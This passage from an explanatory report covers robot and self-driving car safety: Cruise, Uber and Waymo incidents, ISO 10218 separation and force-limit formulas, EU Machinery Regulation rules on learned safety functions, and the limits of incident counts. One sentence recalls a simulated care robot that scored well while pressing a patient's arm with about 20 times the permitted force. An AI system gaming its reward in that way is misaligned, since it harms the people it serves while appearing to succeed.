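| Cruise: prediction of pedestrians' paths | Car sped up while she crossed its lane | Learned |
| Cruise: choice of response after a collision | Car pulled over | Apparently hand-written |
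| Cruise: map | Car did not accept its own lane as a stopping place | Labelling error |
| Cruise: check on wheel speeds | Ended the dragging | Apparently hand-written |

"Probably" and "apparently" mark inferences from how the parts worked. The NTSB mentions machine learning as part of developing such systems but doesn't link it to a particular fault. Koopman, citing Exponent, reports that Cruise's software used machine learning to predict the pedestrian's path. In the 2.6 seconds she took to walk across the taxi's lane, before the Nissan hit her, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk. A rule to slow down regardless of the prediction would have been an easy safeguard to add.

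Most of the parts that failed were therefore hand-written or depended on hand-written rules. This weakens the idea that a conventional safety layer is reliable simply because nobody trained it. A rule may also depend on a learned component for its input. Cruise's rule for pulling over used the same object tracking that had just lost the pedestrian, whereas the check on wheel speeds still worked because it needed no information about pedestrians. Volvo's braking also did not depend on Uber's changing labels, and that independence was a large part of what Uber lost by switching it off.

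Extra braking can make a vehicle less safe. In 2024, Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its US vehicles because, as Smart Cities Dive reported, they might brake unexpectedly when a cyclist or vehicle approached from behind, making a collision more likely. Uber's delay was meant to prevent this kind of error. Uber said that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, but at the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

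### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Later cases have involved larger fleets but produced less public detail about the software. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times since the start of the school year when Waymo's driverless cars illegally passed a stopped school bus. Five of these were in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem. The company then issued a recall. The first fix did not work reliably on the road, even though the law is simple and a person can easily check whether a car obeys it.

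In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that in its computer model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the impact had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with a human driver. But the second figure comes from the company's own model, and it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph outside a school at that time of day. The US regulator opened an investigation.

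There is less evidence about humanoid robots. In November 2025, the former head of product safety at Figure, a US humanoid manufacturer, sued the company for dismissing him. He claimed that he had warned managers that the robots could fracture a person's skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure disputed his account and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The allegations are unproven, but the force a robot exerts can be measured with a force sensor, and standards for industrial robots already set limits for it.

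### Distance and force limits for industrial robots

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, has two parts, and new editions of both came out in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, which it treats as an incomplete machine. Much of the safety depends on the finished installation, since an arm that is harmless carrying a sponge may be dangerous carrying a knife. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers that installation, from design to decommissioning.

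The changeover is not finished everywhere. Britain has withdrawn its 2011 version of Part 2, according to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), but under ÚNMS SR's *Robotics* (2025), Slovakia's 2012 version of Part 1 remains valid until 31 March 2027. Such standards are not laws, but manufacturers commonly use them to show that a machine meets legal requirements.

The new editions describe the required safety functions in more detail. These are specific protective actions, such as stopping the arm when someone opens a gate. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 2 includes many more of them than the previous edition. Engineers rate the reliability of each function by its performance level, from a to e. According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy, the new Part 1 usually requires only level b for very weak robots and a higher level for all others. At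 level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, the control system must average no more than one dangerous failure per million hours.

That figure is calculated from component failure rates and the way the system detects faults. It does not measure how often a neural network makes a bad decision. Proving the same rate for a learned controller by testing alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 340 years for a single robot. This is a strong practical reason to put the safety function in a simple, separate device, so that safety does not depend on the learned controller avoiding mistakes.

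One such function, speed and separation monitoring, stops or slows the robot before a person can reach it. The method comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, whose content is now in Part 2. The minimum distance is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed towards the person, T_r the time the system takes to react, T_s the time the robot takes to stop and B the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and Z for errors in measuring both positions.

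Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds, during which it travels 0.15 metres. If no sensor measures the person's speed, the specification assumes 1.6 m/s. With 0.2 metres for C and 0.06 for Z, the distance is

1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.06 = 1.15 metres

More than half of this distance is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. At half the speed and with the same braking force, the robot needs only 0.75 metres, so it can work closer to people. A scanner that makes ten scans per second can add another 0.1 seconds to the reaction time, which adds 26 centimetres at full speed.

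This formula does not include the reward function or the policy, so the calculation holds whatever the controller proposes, as long as the speed limit, sensor and brakes work. These safeguards act as a safety filter like those in the simulations, so a policy trained with them may never learn to keep its distance by itself.

Where contact is allowed, Part 2 also covers power and force limiting. The 2016 specification sets a maximum force for each part of the body. If the robot clamps someone against a surface, it may press with up to 140 newtons on the chest, 150 on the upper arm and 65 on the face. For a brief impact in which the person can move away, the limits double for most parts of the body, but the specification does not permit contact with the face. Separate pressure limits apply to sharp or narrow surfaces. The simulated care robot that scored well while pressing on a patient's arm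 with over 3,000 newtons exerted about 20 times the clamping limit.

An engineer can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring:

v = F / √(kμ)

Here F is the permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is the reduced mass of the robot and the body part, 1/(1/m_robot + 1/m_body). For the chest, the specification gives a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 15 kg, μ is 10.9 kg, and a permitted force of 280 newtons for a brief impact gives a speed limit of 0.54 m/s. A low-level controller can enforce this limit without any information about the task.

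These rules have two gaps for learning robots. Part 1 of the ISO standard does not cover consumer products, medical robots or service robots in places open to the public, so a delivery robot in a hospital corridor with visitors would need other standards. The distance formula also protects people only if a stopped robot is safe. A robot arm can usually hold its position, but a humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person it stopped for. The simulated humanoid fell away from the protected area only because its filter controlled the direction of the fall. ISO has been working on a separate standard, 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively.

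### Learned safety functions in EU law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) distinguishes machines that learn from machines whose safety depends on learning. It will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. As of October 2026, the directive still governs new machines, though manufacturers are preparing for the change.

The regulation lists products that need an independent assessment before they go on sale. Two entries concern machine learning. One covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and the other covers machines with such systems built in, but applies only to the systems themselves. Manufacturers can't certify these themselves and have to involve an approved outside body.

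A factory robot with a learned policy and a conventional laser scanner that stops it would not fall under these entries, since the scanner ensures the safety function. If the manufacturer replaced the scanner's fixed logic with a neural network that determines when people are in danger, the robot might fall under them. The learned filters in the simulation experiments are closer to the second case. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of the safety function, in addition to the difficulty of proving reliability by testing.

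The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. A network that keeps learning after sale qualifies, but one that the manufacturer trained once and then froze may not, because it no longer evolves. Its behaviour still comes from data, though, and is just as hard to inspect. Excluding frozen networks would exempt most of the policies described so far, which stop learning before anyone uses them. Covering any trained network with a safety function seems closer to the purpose of the rule.

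The regulation also says that the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machines act outside their defined task and movement space, and that it must be possible to correct the machines at all times. Manufacturers must enable recording of data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year. The limit on task and movement space is in effect a constraint outside the reward function. It is easy to check for a robot arm behind a fence, but much harder for a humanoid that takes spoken instructions, because its task can change with each instruction.

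### Incident reports and disengagement counts

Recorded data would help investigators, because they can tell little from incident counts about what a robot has learned. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents across all of Uber's test sites. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. None of the 37 involved the test car hitting a pedestrian. But 50,000 runs without such a collision are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as one in about 17,000 runs. The software also changed during that time, so the total doesn't describe any single version.

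There is even less evidence about safeguards that act only after something has gone wrong. NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports from Cruise, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision with one. Cruise's cars had therefore faced the choice between pulling over and staying put after hitting a pedestrian at most five times. A simulation of someone lying in front of the car might have shown that the rule was wrong, which millions of uneventful miles could not have done.

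Even simple injury counts can differ between sources. The law firm's report in the Cruise filing describes the October crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, while NHTSA lists three pedestrian collisions with injuries. The two may cover different periods or use different definitions. Reports also depend on what companies disclose. The law firm found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash but did not mention it in their first meetings with regulators, relying instead on a video to show it. Internet problems probably prevented officials in three of those meetings from seeing the video properly. An official who heard only the spoken account would have recorded a collision but missed the safeguard's failure.

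California has for years required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, which are times when the software gives up control or the driver takes over for safety reasons. Like a falling intervention rate in training, a falling count may reflect less attentive drivers or a move to easier roads instead of better software. Uber instructed its operators to take over only when a collision was imminent, and not just because the software had misclassified something, so a car could repeatedly mislabel pedestrians without adding to the count.

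A count of disengagements doesn't show whether the operator intervened in time. The log of the Tempe trip contains one about 19 minutes before the crash, when the system handed over control, and another 0.02 seconds before impact, when the operator turned the wheel. The count would still have been two if she had turned the wheel in time.

To find out what a policy has learned, engineers would need to record both the action it proposed and the action the machine executed, and note which safeguard changed it. They could then replay the same situations in a simulator with each safeguard switched off in turn. Uber came close to this after the crash, when it ran newer software through a simulated reconstruction of the scene. The simulated car identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The test covered one scene that the engineers already knew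 about, so it provides little evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.
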